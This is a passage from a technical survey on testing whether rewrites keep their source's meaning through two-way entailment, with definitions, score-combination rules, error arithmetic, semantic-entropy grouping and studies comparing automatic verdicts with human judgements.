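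Mutual entailment ignores tone, which is partly an advantage for style transfer. A user who asks for a politer version of an angry letter wants the anger removed, so a test that rejected every change of tone would reject every successful rewrite. But mutual entailment would also accept a rewrite that made a neutral letter contemptuous, so a user who cares about tone needs to check it separately.

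### Accepted paraphrases that fail the definition

In *Adding Semantics to Data-Driven Paraphrasing*, Pavlick, Bos and colleagues (2015) reject the claim that texts with the same meaning must entail each other. They call the definition of paraphrase as two-way entailment "wrong", because paraphrases are often more nuanced and existing collections do not match it. Their evidence comes from the Paraphrase Database, which Ganitkevitch, Van Durme and Callison-Burch (2013) introduced in *PPDB* with more than 220 million English pairs. The database treats two English phrases as paraphrases if they translate the same foreign phrase.

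Pavlick and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of phrases from the database. The workers judged whether the two phrases meant the same thing, one was more specific than the other, they were opposites or excluded each other, they were related in some other way, or they were unrelated. Five workers judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority label. Workers answered 82% of the control questions correctly and agreed moderately well with one another (Fleiss's kappa was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

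The database comes in six sizes, and the smaller versions keep only the more reliable pairs. The most common relation was equivalence in the smallest version, which has about 700,000 pairs, and independence in the largest, which has over 77 million. Pavlick and colleagues also labelled about 5,000 pairs whose phrases occurred in a set of sentences used to test entailment systems. Only about 9% of these were equivalent, as "distant" and "remote" are. In about 26%, one phrase was more specific than the other, as "little girl" is more specific than "girl". About 39% were unrelated.

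Much of this evidence is about the database rather than about paraphrase. For example, the database pairs "nobody" with "someone", which no reasonable definition of paraphrase would include. Pairs in which only one phrase entails the other are better evidence, because Pavlick and colleagues call them true paraphrases. But that is a choice to use the word "paraphrase" broadly, and it does not show that "little girl" and "girl" mean the same thing. Although Pavlick and colleagues reject the assumption that every paraphrase is equivalent, their own formula for equivalence requires each phrase to apply to everything the other applies to, which is mutual entailment for phrases.

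Bhagat and Hovy explicitly adopt the broad usage, defining quasi-paraphrases as phrases or sentences that convey approximately the same meaning in different words. They sort the changes that produce them into 25 classes. For most classes, they applied the change to words in ten news sentences and asked two annotators whether each result was a paraphrase. The table gives some of their examples, the share of judgements that accepted the change, and the directions in which entailment holds between the two sentences in each example.

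| Type of change | Example | Accepted | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | "Pat loves Chris" / "Chris is loved by Pat" | 85% | Both directions |
| General or specific word | "Pat is flying in this weekend" / "Pat is flying in this Saturday" | 80% | Second to first only |
| Tense | "Pat loved Chris" / "Pat loves Chris" | 70% | Neither |
| Modality | "Google must buy YouTube" / "Google bought YouTube" | 80% | Neither |
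| Possible future effect | "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" / "Google bought YouTube" | 70% | Neither |
| Outside knowledge | "We must work hard to win this election" / the same sentence with "The Democrats" in place of "We" | 95% | Both, if the speaker's party is known |

The annotators judged sentences other than these examples. Each percentage comes from only 20 judgements, so a 5-point gap is a single answer. The pairs for outside knowledge came from collections that already listed them as paraphrases, so the 95% is unsurprising. Even so, annotators often accepted kinds of change that can break entailment in both directions.

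Changes of tense, modality and possible future effect are not very common. In 30 sentence pairs from each of two paraphrase collections, they together made up about 6% of the labelled changes in one and 5% in the other. But each pair contained about five to seven changes, so a small percentage of changes can affect a much larger share of sentences.

The results show that people call texts paraphrases when they mean roughly the same thing. This is compatible with the claim that texts with exactly the same meaning entail each other. The results also show that labels from paraphrase collections are a poor guide for checking that a rewrite keeps its source's content. An investor, for example, would not accept "Google bought YouTube" as a restyled version of "Google is in talks to buy YouTube".

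Questions and commands are a better counterexample. "So, can we please get out of here?" and "So is it okay if we please go?" mean much the same thing, but neither is true or false, so strictly speaking neither entails the other. Nighojkar and Licato noted that entailment does not properly apply to this pair, but their model labelled it as mutually entailing. It gave the same label to "Break a leg!" and "Fracture a leg!", which suggests that its labels for such sentences are not reliable.

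Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis propose a way to extend the definition to questions. They represent "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" as a statement that a certain unknown person painted it, use the same symbol for that person in the two questions being compared, and then test the resulting statements for mutual entailment. Something similar might work for requests, by comparing the conditions under which someone would have complied. Without such an extension, the definition covers only the statements in an email or a set of instructions.

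### Paraphrase relative to a context

Some accepted paraphrases fail the definition only because the sentences are read out of context. "We must work hard to win this election" entails nothing about the Democrats unless the reader knows who is speaking. To handle such cases, *Paraphrase Identification via Textual Inference* (Shi, Hauer and colleagues, 2024) defines paraphrase relative to a context C, which can include the surrounding situation and general knowledge. The paper defines four relations between sentences S₁ and S₂.

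| | Works the same both ways | Has a direction |
|---|---|---|
| No context given | SEQ(S₁, S₂), semantic equivalence: the sentences convey the same meaning | TE(S₁, S₂), textual entailment: S₂ follows from S₁ |
| Context C given | PR(C, S₁, S₂), paraphrase: the sentences convey the same meaning given C | TI(C, S₁, S₂), textual inference: S₂ follows from S₁ given C |

They connect the relations with three assumptions, in which ∀C means "for every context C":

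- SEQ(S₁, S₂) ⇔ TE(S₁, S₂) ∧ TE(S₂, S₁)
- SEQ(S₁, S₂) ⇔ ∀C: PR(C, S₁, S₂)
- TE(S₁, S₂) ⇔ ∀C: TI(C, S₁, S₂)

Their Proposition 1 then gives the two-way definition for a particular context:

PR(C, S₁, S₂) ⇔ TI(C, S₁, S₂) ∧ TI(C, S₂, S₁)

TE here is narrower than textual entailment in Korman and colleagues' sense because it must hold in every context. "This man is surfing" does not entail "A man is on water" in this sense, since he might be surfing the web. If the context makes clear that he is at the beach, the second sentence can be inferred from the first, so TI holds. Because NLI annotators rely on such knowledge, Shi and colleagues treat the "entailment" label as TI.

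Proposition 1 does not follow from the three assumptions. They imply only that two sentences are paraphrases in every context if and only if each follows from the other in every context. The two conditions could still differ in a given context. One way to derive Proposition 1 starts from Shi and colleagues' informal reading of TI(C, S₁, S₂), which is that C and S₁ together entail S₂. Suppose we also read PR(C, S₁, S₂) as saying that C with S₁ is equivalent to C with S₂. By the first assumption, PR then holds exactly when each combined text entails the other. Since both texts contain C, this is true exactly when C with S₁ entails S₂ and C with S₂ entails S₁, which is Proposition 1.

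Adding a context explains the election example, but it does not explain every paraphrase that annotators accept. Shi and colleagues discuss a pair from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, a collection of news sentences. One sentence mentions six Democrats who "have qualified" for a primary ballot, and the other mentions six Democrats and two Republicans. The corpus labels the pair a paraphrase, but a reader could not infer anything about the Republicans from the first sentence. Shi and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency in the corpus, not a counterexample to their proposition.

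That is a fair description of this pair, but the defence could be used against any counterexample. Shi and colleagues also suggest that "context" in practice includes the labelling habits of a particular dataset, and they train their models further on each dataset to capture those habits. If C can include whatever makes annotators accept a pair, Proposition 1 cannot be wrong, and it is no longer a claim about meaning.

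The proposition is more useful with limits on C. For a rewrite, C could be what the intended readers know together with the parts of the document that stay unchanged. It must not include the source passage, or the backward direction would hold for any rewrite. Under these limits, the verdict on Rewrite C, which drops "in March" from the committee sentence, depends on the rest of the document. If the preceding sentence already places the refund in March, readers can still infer the date and the rewrite keeps the meaning. A program can account for this by putting the preceding sentence before both texts, much as Kuhn and colleagues attach the question to each answer before comparing them.

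## From two model outputs to one verdict

A program needs a rule to combine the test's two outputs into one verdict, and two reasonable rules can give opposite verdicts on the same outputs.

### Running the model twice

The procedure has four steps:

1. The program joins the two texts into one sequence, with the source first, the rewrite second and a special separator between them.
2. The NLI model reads the sequence and assigns a probability to each of its three labels. The probabilities add up to 1, and the most probable label is the model's answer.
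3. The program joins the texts in the opposite order and runs the model again.
4. The program combines the two labels, or the two entailment probabilities, into a verdict.

Babakov, Dale and colleagues (2022) call a model that reads both texts together a "cross-encoder" in *A large-scale computational study of content preservation measures for text style transfer*. A bi-encoder converts each text into a vector separately, and a program then usually measures the angle between the two vectors. The angle is the same whichever text comes first, so it doesn't show whether a rewrite has added or lost something. A cross-encoder trained on NLI data can show this, but it has to run twice, once with the texts in each order.

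Take rewrite C from the committee example, which drops "in March". Suppose a model returns these probabilities:

| Direction | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward: source entails rewrite | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Backward: rewrite entails source | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

The forward output is right. The backward output is wrong, though not by much, because the correct label is neutral.

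### Combining the labels

The strict rule, which Kuhn and colleagues use, requires both labels to be entailment. Rewrite C passes because its backward entailment probability, 0.55, is the largest of the three. An entailment probability of 0.40 would also be enough if the other two were 0.35 and 0.25, and it would count the same as 0.97.

A more lenient rule requires only that neither label is contradiction and at least one is entailment. The strict rule accepts one of the nine possible pairs of labels, and the lenient rule accepts three. The lenient rule can suit tasks in which a rewriter may leave out details, but it also accepts additions. A perfect model would give rewrites B, C and D one entailment label and one neutral label each, so all three would pass, including B, which claims that the committee approved none of the grants.

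### Combining the probabilities

A program can also compute a score from the two entailment probabilities and compare it with a threshold. The table shows five such formulas applied to rewrite C with a threshold of 0.6. The last column gives the lowest backward probability that would still pass if the forward probability stayed at 0.97.

| Rule | Calculation | Score | Verdict | Lowest passing backward probability |
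|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.97 × 0.55 | 0.53 | Fail | 0.62 |
| Minimum | The smaller value | 0.55 | Fail | 0.60 |
| Harmonic mean | 2 × 0.97 × 0.55 ÷ (0.97 + 0.55) | 0.70 | Pass | 0.43 |
| Arithmetic mean | (0.97 + 0.55) ÷ 2 | 0.76 | Pass | 0.23 |
| Maximum | The larger value | 0.97 | Pass | 0 |

Only the product and the minimum estimate the chance that both directions hold. If the model's probabilities were accurate, that chance would be at least 0.97 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.52 and at most 0.55, however the two directions were related. It would equal the product if they were independent. The arithmetic mean is the expected share of directions that hold, so near-certainty in one direction can make up for serious doubt in the other. The maximum ignores the weaker direction, so a rewrite needs to do well in only one.

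The minimum is the easiest rule to interpret for a pass-or-fail check, because a rewrite passes exactly when both probabilities reach the threshold. The product also penalises moderate doubt in both directions. Two probabilities of 0.75 have a product of 0.56, which fails at a threshold of 0.6, while their minimum passes. The same threshold is therefore stricter under some rules than others. A threshold of 0.8 for the arithmetic mean would guarantee that neither probability was below 0.6, but it would reject the rewrite that scored 0.75 in both directions.

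Babakov and colleagues call the product, the arithmetic mean and the harmonic mean the most natural ways to combine the two scores. They used the arithmetic mean because it did best in their preliminary experiments. They judged each measure by how closely its ranking of rewrites matched a ranking based on human ratings. This comparison needs no threshold. A mean may do well at it because human raters often give partial credit to a rewrite with one fault. The result does not show that the mean is the best rule for accepting or rejecting rewrites.

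None of the five formulas shows which direction has the lower probability. If the forward probability were 0.55 and the backward probability 0.97, every score would be the same, but the lower probability would suggest an added claim instead of a lost one. The formulas also leave out how the remaining probability divides between neutral and contradiction. A program can keep this information by reporting both outputs with the verdict. It can also set a separate threshold for each direction, which makes sense when additions would do more harm than omissions.

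### A trained combination: the Mutual Implication Score

Babakov and colleagues also built the Mutual Implication Score, a measure that learns how to combine the two directions. In an ordinary NLI model, an encoder converts the joined texts into lists of numbers called hidden states, and a small classifier converts the hidden states into three probabilities. The Mutual Implication Score runs the encoder on both orders of the texts and joins the two sets of final hidden states. A new classifier is trained to convert the combined list into one score between 0 and 1, so it receives much more information than two entailment probabilities.

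They began with RoBERTa-large, a language model that other researchers had already trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and two other NLI collections. They then trained it for two passes over Quora Question Pairs, in which each pair is labelled for whether its two questions have the same meaning. In this second stage they updated only the classifier and the encoder's last layer, which left the rest of the encoder as it was after NLI training. The resulting scores matched human ratings of style transfer more closely than averaged NLI scores did.

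However, the score no longer measures mutual entailment directly. The second-stage labels record whether people consider two questions equivalent, which is often a looser standard. The score may also change when the two texts are swapped, and a low score does not show which direction failed. The score is a reasonable way to rank rewrites, but finding out what a rewrite added or lost still requires the two separate outputs.

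### How errors combine

The strict rule rejects more faithful rewrites than a one-way test does, because a rewrite must pass in both directions. Suppose a model correctly labels 95% of true entailments in each direction, and its errors in the two directions are independent. A faithful rewrite then passes with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the test rejects nearly 10% of them. For the test to pass 95% of faithful rewrites, the model would have to correctly label about 97.5% of true entailments in each direction.

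How well the test catches bad rewrites depends on whether entailment fails in one direction or both. The table shows how often each kind of rewrite would pass if the same model wrongly predicted entailment in 10% of the cases where it does not hold, and predicted neutral whenever it did not predict entailment. These rates are illustrative.

| Rewrite | Both labels must be entailment | One entailment label is enough |
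|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90.25% | 99.75% |
| Wrong in one direction | 9.5% | 95.5% |
| Wrong in both directions | 1% | 19% |

When entailment fails in only one direction, as it does for B, C and D, running the model in that direction catches almost as many bad rewrites as running it in both. The model wrongly reports entailment in the failing direction 10% of the time, so a one-way test there would pass 10% of these rewrites. A two-way test also requires the model to report entailment in the other direction, which it correctly does 95% of the time, so it passes 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5%. The second run is still necessary because nobody knows in advance which direction will fail.

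A rewrite that fails entailment in both directions passes the test only if both runs are wrong, and the 1% figure assumes that their errors are independent. The errors are probably correlated, because both runs use the same model and the same words. For example, the rewrite "All twelve grants were approved; about half of the money was returned in March" contradicts the source but shares most of its words. The overlap is the same in both orders, so a model that relies on shared words could output "entailment" twice.

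If *e* is the error rate in each direction and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the probability of two errors is

*e*² + ρ*e*(1 − *e*).

With an error rate of 10%, a correlation of 0.5 raises the pass rate for these rewrites from 1% to 5.5%. A correlation of 1 raises it to 10%, so the second run adds no protection. For faithful rewrites, correlation reduces errors. If the model's misses tend to fall on the same pairs, fewer faithful rewrites fail, and their pass rate rises from 90.25% towards 95%.

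The proportion of bad rewrites also affects how reliable a verdict is. Suppose that of 1,000 rewrites, 900 are faithful, 80 are wrong in one direction and 20 are wrong in both. With the rates above and independent errors, the strict rule passes about 820, of which only about 8 are wrong. It rejects about 180, of which about 88, almost half, are faithful.

### Sorting several texts into groups

Kuhn and colleagues group a model's answers by meaning to compute semantic entropy, their measure of uncertainty. Their program processes the answers one at a time, each with the question attached. The first answer starts a group. The program compares each later answer with the first member of each existing group and adds it to a group if the labels in both directions are entailment. An answer that matches no group starts a new one.

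Comparing an answer with only one member of each group can save many runs of the NLI model. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair would take 90 runs. If all ten mean the same thing, the program makes only nine comparisons, or 18 runs. This shortcut is safe if equivalence is transitive, so that an answer that matches one member of a group matches them all. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their test sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so it is not strictly transitive and the groups might depend on the order of comparison.

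Suppose three answers to a question about the height of a tower are "about 100 metres" (P), "about 105 metres" (Q) and "about 110 metres" (R). The test might well find that P and Q entail each other, and that Q and R do, but that P and R do not. If each answer joins the first group it matches, the grouping depends on which answer comes first.

| Order | Groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R or P, R, Q | {P, Q} and {R} | 0.64 |
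| Q, P, R or Q, R, P | {P, Q, R} | 0 |
| R, P, Q or R, Q, P | {Q, R} and {P} | 0.64 |

The entropy column treats each group's share of the answers as its probability. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this version when a language model's output probabilities are unavailable. The same three answers can indicate complete certainty or considerable uncertainty, depending on how they are grouped. Kuhn and colleagues report that this causes no noticeable problem, since most of their pairs were clearly equivalent or clearly different. Short answers to factual questions make such clear cases more likely, though, because longer texts leave more room for near-equivalence.

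One response is to fix the order, as Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) do in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* by taking answers in decreasing order of probability. This makes the groups repeatable, but a different order would still produce different groups.

Another response is to compare every pair of answers, link those that entail each other, and treat all answers connected by links as one group. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) does this in an audit of models that answer questions about images. The order then has no effect, but P and R end up together even though they failed the test, and a long enough chain could join answers that are far apart in meaning. Liao and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which flagged 138 suspicious cases instead of 142 and kept 18 of the 20 most suspicious. Chaining seems to have made little difference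 to their audit, although they compared the flagged cases and did not check the groups directly.

No grouping can match all three verdicts in the tower example, because being in the same group is transitive and the verdicts are not. This problem can arise when a program groups candidate rewrites by comparing them with one another, but not when it compares each rewrite only with the source.

Correct verdicts can also produce unhelpful groups. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that was asked when a television service launched and answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The program put these answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, although the difference probably did not matter to the person asking. The same strictness is useful for checking a rewrite, because replacing "1 October 1998" with "1998" loses information.

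### Language models as the judge

A general-purpose language model can replace the NLI model if it is prompted to judge entailment. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) give Llama-3-70B-Instruct a question with two possible answers and ask whether the first answer semantically entails the second. The model must reply with "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral".

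The prompt gives several solved examples before the real question. In one, the first answer is that Simple Simon met a pie-man, and the second lists a pie-man, a horse, a cow and a fox. The correct reply is neutral, since the first answer does not support the other three meetings. After the model replies to the real question, the program swaps that question's two answers and asks again. It treats them as equivalent only if the reply is "entailment" both times.

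A prompted judge's standard for entailment depends partly on its prompt. Liao and colleagues ask a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for a yes or no in each direction. They tell it to ignore differences in "wording or detail level" and to consider whether the core claim of one answer covers that of the other. This suits their audit, which is meant to find models that take an unusual stance on a subject. But a judge that followed the instruction would probably answer yes in both directions for rewrite C, because a missing month is a difference in detail. Results from a prompted judge should therefore be published with the prompt.

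The format of the judge's reply limits which combination rules a program can use. A yes-or-no reply does not separate contradiction from neutral, so the program cannot apply the lenient rule. A one-word label comes without a probability, so the program cannot use the minimum, the product or the means. If the program can read the judge's output probabilities, it can compute a score by comparing the probability that the reply begins with "yes" to the probability that it begins with "no".

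Manchingal and colleagues obtain a score in this way, but they ask whether two responses give the same answer to a question. This takes one prompt instead of the two needed for the two-way test, but it does not define sameness, which mutual entailment was supposed to do. They give the prompt to five separately trained versions of one language model and group two responses only if all five favour "yes". Requiring agreement reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. If each version accepted 95% of equivalent pairs and their errors were independent, all five would accept only 77% of those pairs. The versions share most of their weights, so their errors are probably correlated and the real loss is probably smaller.

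Programs can also misread replies. *Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge and asks it for one of the three labels. The paper's pseudocode counts any reply containing the word "entailment" as a yes, so "no entailment" would also count. The prompt makes such replies unlikely, but a safer program would accept only an exact label and repeat the request otherwise.

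### Long texts

A single label summarizes a long passage poorly, because most of its claims may match the other text while one does not. Farquhar and colleagues faced this problem when they applied semantic entropy to biographies GPT-4 had written of 21 people. They automatically split the biographies into 150 factual claims, and a language model wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then gave three new answers to each question. The program sorted these answers and the original claim into groups, computed the entropy, and averaged it over each claim's questions.

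To check a rewrite in each direction, a program can split one text into claims and keep the other whole. In the forward direction, the whole source is the premise and each claim in the rewrite is a hypothesis. The backward direction swaps the two texts. The premises are then longer than the hypotheses, as in most SNLI and MultiNLI pairs. Keeping the premise whole also preserves any sentence that cancels an inference or shows what a pronoun refers to. When a claim fails, the user can see which part of the rewrite to inspect.

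Splitting introduces its own errors. If the program reduces "The committee did not approve all twelve grants" to the claim that the committee considered twelve grants, the backward check cannot detect a rewrite that omits the decision. A claim can also become ambiguous without its context. For example, "half of the money was returned" does not specify which money.

The program also needs a rule to combine the results for separate claims. Averaging can hide a serious error: if nine claims score 0.98 and one scores 0.05, the mean is 0.89, which would pass most thresholds. Using the minimum score exposes the error, but requiring every claim to pass also rejects many faithful rewrites. If each text contains ten claims and the model correctly labels each true entailment 95% of the time, with independent errors, a faithful rewrite passes all 20 checks with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For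 long texts, it is usually better to send the failed claims to a second judge or a human reader than to reject the whole rewrite.

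## How often the verdict agrees with human readers

The two-way test agrees with human readers roughly nine times in ten on short answers to factual questions. Agreement varies far more on whole sentences, mainly because some people labeling them required exactly the same meaning and others accepted roughly the same meaning.

### Short answers

Kuhn and colleagues, who introduced semantic entropy in 2023, labelled 300 generated answers by hand for sameness of meaning. Their entailment test matched these labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. These overall accuracies do not separate false acceptances from false rejections.

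In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called POTATO from 131 questions that each have several correct answers, such as one asking for a piece of music by Beethoven. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered every question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. McCabe and colleagues then sorted the same answers automatically, using the two-way test with a small NLI model, the same test with GPT-4o-mini as a prompted judge, and grouping by the distance between embeddings. The table shows how often each method agreed with the person about whether two answers belonged together.

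| Method | Questions whose answers had several meanings | Questions whose answers all meant the same |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way test, NLI model | 85% | 89% |
| Two-way test, GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 80% |
| Embedding distance, best setting in each column | 82% | 80% |

Every disagreement in the last column is a false rejection, because the person had put all the answers in one group. The NLI model separated 11% of those pairs, and GPT-4o-mini separated 20%.

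GPT-4o-mini did better than the NLI model on normalised mutual information, which measures how closely two groupings match. It scored 0.72 against 0.64 on the questions with several meanings, and 0.71 against 0.61 on those with one. When all the answers belong in one group, a perfect match usually scores 1 and anything else 0. If McCabe and colleagues followed this convention, GPT-4o-mini grouped 71% of the single-meaning questions perfectly and the NLI model 61%. GPT-4o-mini would then have made mistakes on fewer of these questions but split the answers more badly when it did. McCabe and colleagues judged the two methods roughly similar and used the NLI model because it was cheaper. Their comparison relies on one annotator, and GPT-4o-mini judged answers it had written itself.

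*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) looked for false acceptances. A small NLI model compared 297,463 pairs of answers to questions from TriviaQA and a similar collection, and merged 9,812 of them as mutually entailing. One rater examined a random 200 of the merged pairs and found 175 acceptable, 9 debatable and 16 clearly wrong. The error rate was therefore 8%, though with a sample this small the true rate could be from about 5% to 13%. Ten of the 16 errors paired two different names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi".

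Overall accuracy can also hide false acceptances. If 8% of the merged pairs are wrong, there are about 785 wrong merges, but these are only 0.3% of all the comparisons and would barely lower accuracy measured over every pair.

The rater used a standard suited to trivia, accepting "Yale" and "Yale University" as a match, along with other pairs in which one answer had an extra qualifier. In a rewrite, a missing qualifier might be a lost claim, so a stricter rater would have found more errors. Chejarla did not audit the pairs that the model did not group together, so the study gives no false rejection rate.

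Chejarla also compared the NLI model with a much simpler rule, which treats two answers as the same only if they are identical apart from capitalization, punctuation and articles. Switching from this rule to the NLI model made every method that relies on agreement between answers slightly worse at detecting wrong answers. The area under the ROC curve, the chance that a method ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, fell by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points. Chejarla did not test whether the wrong merges caused the fall.

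### Language models as judges

POTATO allows a direct comparison between an NLI model and a prompted judge because both were scored against the same human labels. Other recent studies compare a prompted judge with people but don't include an NLI model, and their results depend on what the judge has to decide.

Agreement is highest when the judge has a reference answer and clear instructions. In *CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark of questions about privacy-protected records, the judge checks whether an answer matches the reference, with instructions to ignore wording, order and formatting and to reject contradictions and mismatched quantities. Cohen's kappa between the judge and human annotators was 0.91, and between 0.88 and 0.93 in each of the three subject areas.

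Grouping several answers is harder. For *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts gave each of 100 lists of five answers a confidence score based on how the answers grouped by meaning, and settled their differences by discussion. Judges from the Qwen2.5 family gave the same score as the experts for 66% of the lists and came within one point for 91%. The weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.79. A single misplaced answer can change a list's score, so the 34% of lists scored differently is not an error rate for individual pairs.

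The evidence closest to long texts comes from *LongRecall* (2025), which checks whether a long answer contains the facts in a reference. Three language models and several people labelled pairs of facts, one from the reference and one from the generated answer. The table gives the agreement (Fleiss's kappa) on two collections of questions.

| Comparison | QAMPARI | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators with one another | 0.83 | 0.85 |
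| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the human majority | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with the human majority | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with the human majority | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The best judge agreed with the annotators' majority vote about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. This comparison slightly favors the judge, since a majority vote removes some individual errors. The judges also compared single facts, so the study did not test whether they could find a changed fact inside a paragraph.

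Two studies of reworded questions report still higher agreement. For *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators judged whether 1,072 pairs of wordings meant exactly the same thing. They agreed with an automatic checking pipeline on 96.9% to 98.0% of the pairs, depending on the benchmark. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) filters reworded questions with a language model and an NLI model together, and human agreement was above 92% on all four datasets. In both studies the annotators checked wordings that the filter had kept, so the figures show that few bad wordings got through, but not how many good ones the filter discarded. The figures also depend on the program that produced the wordings, because agreement would be high even without a filter if that program rarely changed the meaning.

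A prompted judge's verdicts can change with the wording of its instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found low consistency when judges received reworded versions of the same evaluation prompt. When annotators scored how well the versions matched in the task they set, the average was 76 out of 100, so real differences between the prompts may explain part of the inconsistency. An NLI model takes no instructions, so its results are easier to reproduce, though not necessarily more accurate.

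Most of the judges named in these studies date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger models. The near-tie on POTATO is therefore weak evidence about how a small NLI model would compare with a language model from 2026.

### Human ratings of rewrites

The broadest evidence on style transfer comes from a 2022 study by Babakov and colleagues, who compared 57 automatic measures with human judgements on 19 datasets, nine of paraphrases and ten of style transfer. They scored each measure by how closely its ranking of rewrites matched the ranking from human ratings of content preservation. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

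The Mutual Implication Score, a trained combination of the two entailment directions, had a mean correlation with human judgments of 0.61 on paraphrases and 0.54 on style transfer. Averaging the two entailment probabilities gave 0.55 to 0.60 on paraphrases and 0.43 to 0.47 on style transfer, depending on the NLI model. The best measures based on overlapping words or characters reached 0.42 on paraphrases and 0.41 on style transfer. Checking entailment was clearly better than counting shared words, but on style transfer other neural measures did equally well, and no two-way measure came first on any of the ten datasets.

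The results also varied with the kind of style. The table sets the Mutual Implication Score beside the best of four other leading measures.

| Change of style | Mutual Implication Score | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Older and modern English | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Removing toxic language | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Sentiment | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The low figure for sentiment arises partly because human raters can apply a different definition of content from the test's. Sentiment transfer turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, or the reverse. If "The soup was excellent" becomes "The soup was awful", neither sentence entails the other, so a two-way test should give the rewrite a low score. A rater who knows the purpose of the task may still give it a high score, because both sentences concern the quality of the soup. There must be other causes too, since the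 other measures also did badly on sentiment.

The figures for formality and older English are more relevant to ordinary rewriting, where the content is supposed to stay the same. Even there, a correlation of 0.69 accounts for only about half of the variation in the human ranking (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Some of the rest is disagreement among the raters. Someone using the test as a filter also needs to know how many faulty rewrites would pass at a given threshold, which a correlation doesn't show.

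### Collections of paraphrases

In 2024, Shi and colleagues tested the strict two-way rule on six collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled as paraphrases or not. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of accepted pairs that are labelled paraphrases) with recall (the share of labelled paraphrases that the test accepts). In the table, the "untuned" RoBERTa model was trained only on NLI data, and the "tuned" model was trained on NLI data and then on examples from the collection it was tested on.

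| Collection | Labelled paraphrases in test set | Random guessing | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT (tweets) | 21% | 27.2 | 10.7 | 83.6 |
| PARADE (computing definitions) | 48% | 51.2 | 27.0 | 75.0 |
| Microsoft corpus (news) | 66% | 56.5 | 35.9 | 92.4 |
| Quora questions | 50% | 50.3 | 53.0 | 92.3 |
| PAWS, from Quora | 28% | 35.0 | 61.4 | 88.7 |
| PAWS, from Wikipedia | 44% | 46.9 | 71.4 | 93.9 |

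The untuned model did worse than random guessing on three collections because it accepted so few pairs. A random guesser accepts half of all pairs and so finds about half of the paraphrases. If every pair the model accepted on PIT was a labelled paraphrase, its F1 of 10.7 means it found only about 6% of the paraphrases there. On the same assumption, it found 22% in the Microsoft corpus. These shares would be slightly higher if some acceptances were wrong.

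Shi and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the collections rather than the method. One of their examples, from the Microsoft corpus, pairs a sentence reporting that a bank has more than 800 employees while Wells Fargo has 2,400 in Washington with a sentence that leaves out Washington. The corpus labels the pair a paraphrase, but a reader of the second sentence could not infer where the 2,400 people work. The results in the table fit this explanation. The untuned model did best on the PAWS pairs, whose paraphrases are unlikely to lose information because they come mostly from rearranging words.

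Klemen and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) provide independent support in *Extracting and Filtering Paraphrases by Bridging Natural Language Inference and Paraphrasing*. They trained a model on a collection's own labels, swapped the sentences in each labelled paraphrase, and flagged the pairs that the model no longer classified as paraphrases. Using the larger of their two models, they flagged 213 of 3,900 paraphrases in the Microsoft corpus and 13,426 of 149,263 in the Quora collection. They checked 100 flagged pairs from each by hand and found that 86 of the Microsoft pairs and 91 of the Quora pairs were not true paraphrases. They note that the compilers of the Microsoft corpus deliberately included pairs that differ somewhat in meaning, to make the collection more varied.

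However, the flagged pairs are only 5% of the labelled paraphrases in the Microsoft corpus and 9% in the Quora collection. The true share of loose labels is probably higher, because a model trained on loose labels will miss many of them. But the untuned two-way test rejected roughly three-quarters of the Microsoft paraphrases. Shi and colleagues illustrate their claim with four pairs but do not report how many rejections were justified, and some were probably the model's mistakes. The Quora collection also consists of questions, to which entailment does not strictly apply. The evidence indicates that the collections use a looser standard than mutual entailment, but this may not explain all of the low scores.

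The tuned scores are also inconclusive. To tune the model, Shi and colleagues turned each labelled paraphrase into two examples of entailment, one in each order. The Wells Fargo pair would be labelled as entailment in both orders, which would train the model to accept omissions. They turned each non-paraphrase into one example of non-entailment, in a randomly chosen order. For pairs where entailment fails in only one direction, about half of these examples would have the wrong label.

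Shi and colleagues also trained the same starting model to predict the paraphrase labels directly, without testing entailment in each direction. It scored 79.6 on PIT, compared with 83.6 for the tuned two-way version, and the two were within 1.5 points on the other five collections. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from learning each collection's standard rather than from checking both directions. A tuned model of this kind is useful for predicting whether people will call two sentences paraphrases, but a poor choice for detecting lost content.

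### Collections built from mutual entailment

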